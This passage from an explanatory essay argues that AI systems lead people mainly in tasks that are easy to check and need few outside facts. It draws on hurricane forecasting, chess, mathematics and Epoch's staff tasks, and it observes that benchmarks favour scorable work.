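| Hurricane paths | Up to 30% at five days | Easy, after a few days | Many, mostly measured |
| World events | None shown | Easy, after weeks or years | Many, often unavailable |
| Persuasion | Ahead of untrained people when little is at stake | Hard when much is at stake | Some, about the listener |
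| Epoch's staff tasks | Behind | Hard: experts mark by hand | Some |

Machines' large leads are all in tasks where results are easy to check and few outside facts are needed. A developer can let a system practise these tasks millions of times and score every attempt automatically. Systems practise Go by playing against themselves, and proof checkers score their attempts at mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 tasks are also easy to check and need few outside facts, but the benchmark's scale stops at the human level.

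Even when forecasts are easy to check, thinking faster helps little if a forecaster can't get more examples or better data. Hurricane and election forecasts can both be checked after the event. DeepMind could train on thousands of cyclones, and satellites measure the atmosphere continuously. But the United States has held only 60 presidential elections, and no instrument measures what voters will decide next month.

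In Epoch's tasks, by contrast, most of what the models needed was already on a computer, so missing facts can't explain most of the failures. The models had trouble judging what was worth doing and whether they had done it well. Because experts have to mark this kind of work by hand, developers can't easily generate millions of scored attempts for training.

This pattern fits Kapoor and colleagues' "growing chasm" better than Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier explanation, speed. Slow calculation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in mathematics, because mathematicians spend most of their time looking for ideas. Machines have still moved ahead there, and the best explanation is that they can try a great many ideas and find out which ones work.

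The leads will change in size because machines passed people at different times. In 2006 the best chess program had an expected score of 57% against the best human player in history, and by 2020 the best program's expected score was 98%. Hurricane models may be at a similar early stage, although the atmosphere limits how much more they can improve. In Epoch's tests, a newer model raised the best average from 65% in October to 82% in November.

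The list of tasks is also a biased sample of intellectual work. Researchers prefer tasks they can score, which are the tasks that suit machines. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the law: a language model can do well on a bar exam, which has definite answers, but reasonable lawyers disagree about how to draft a filing. Much paid work, like drafting a filing, has no definite answer.
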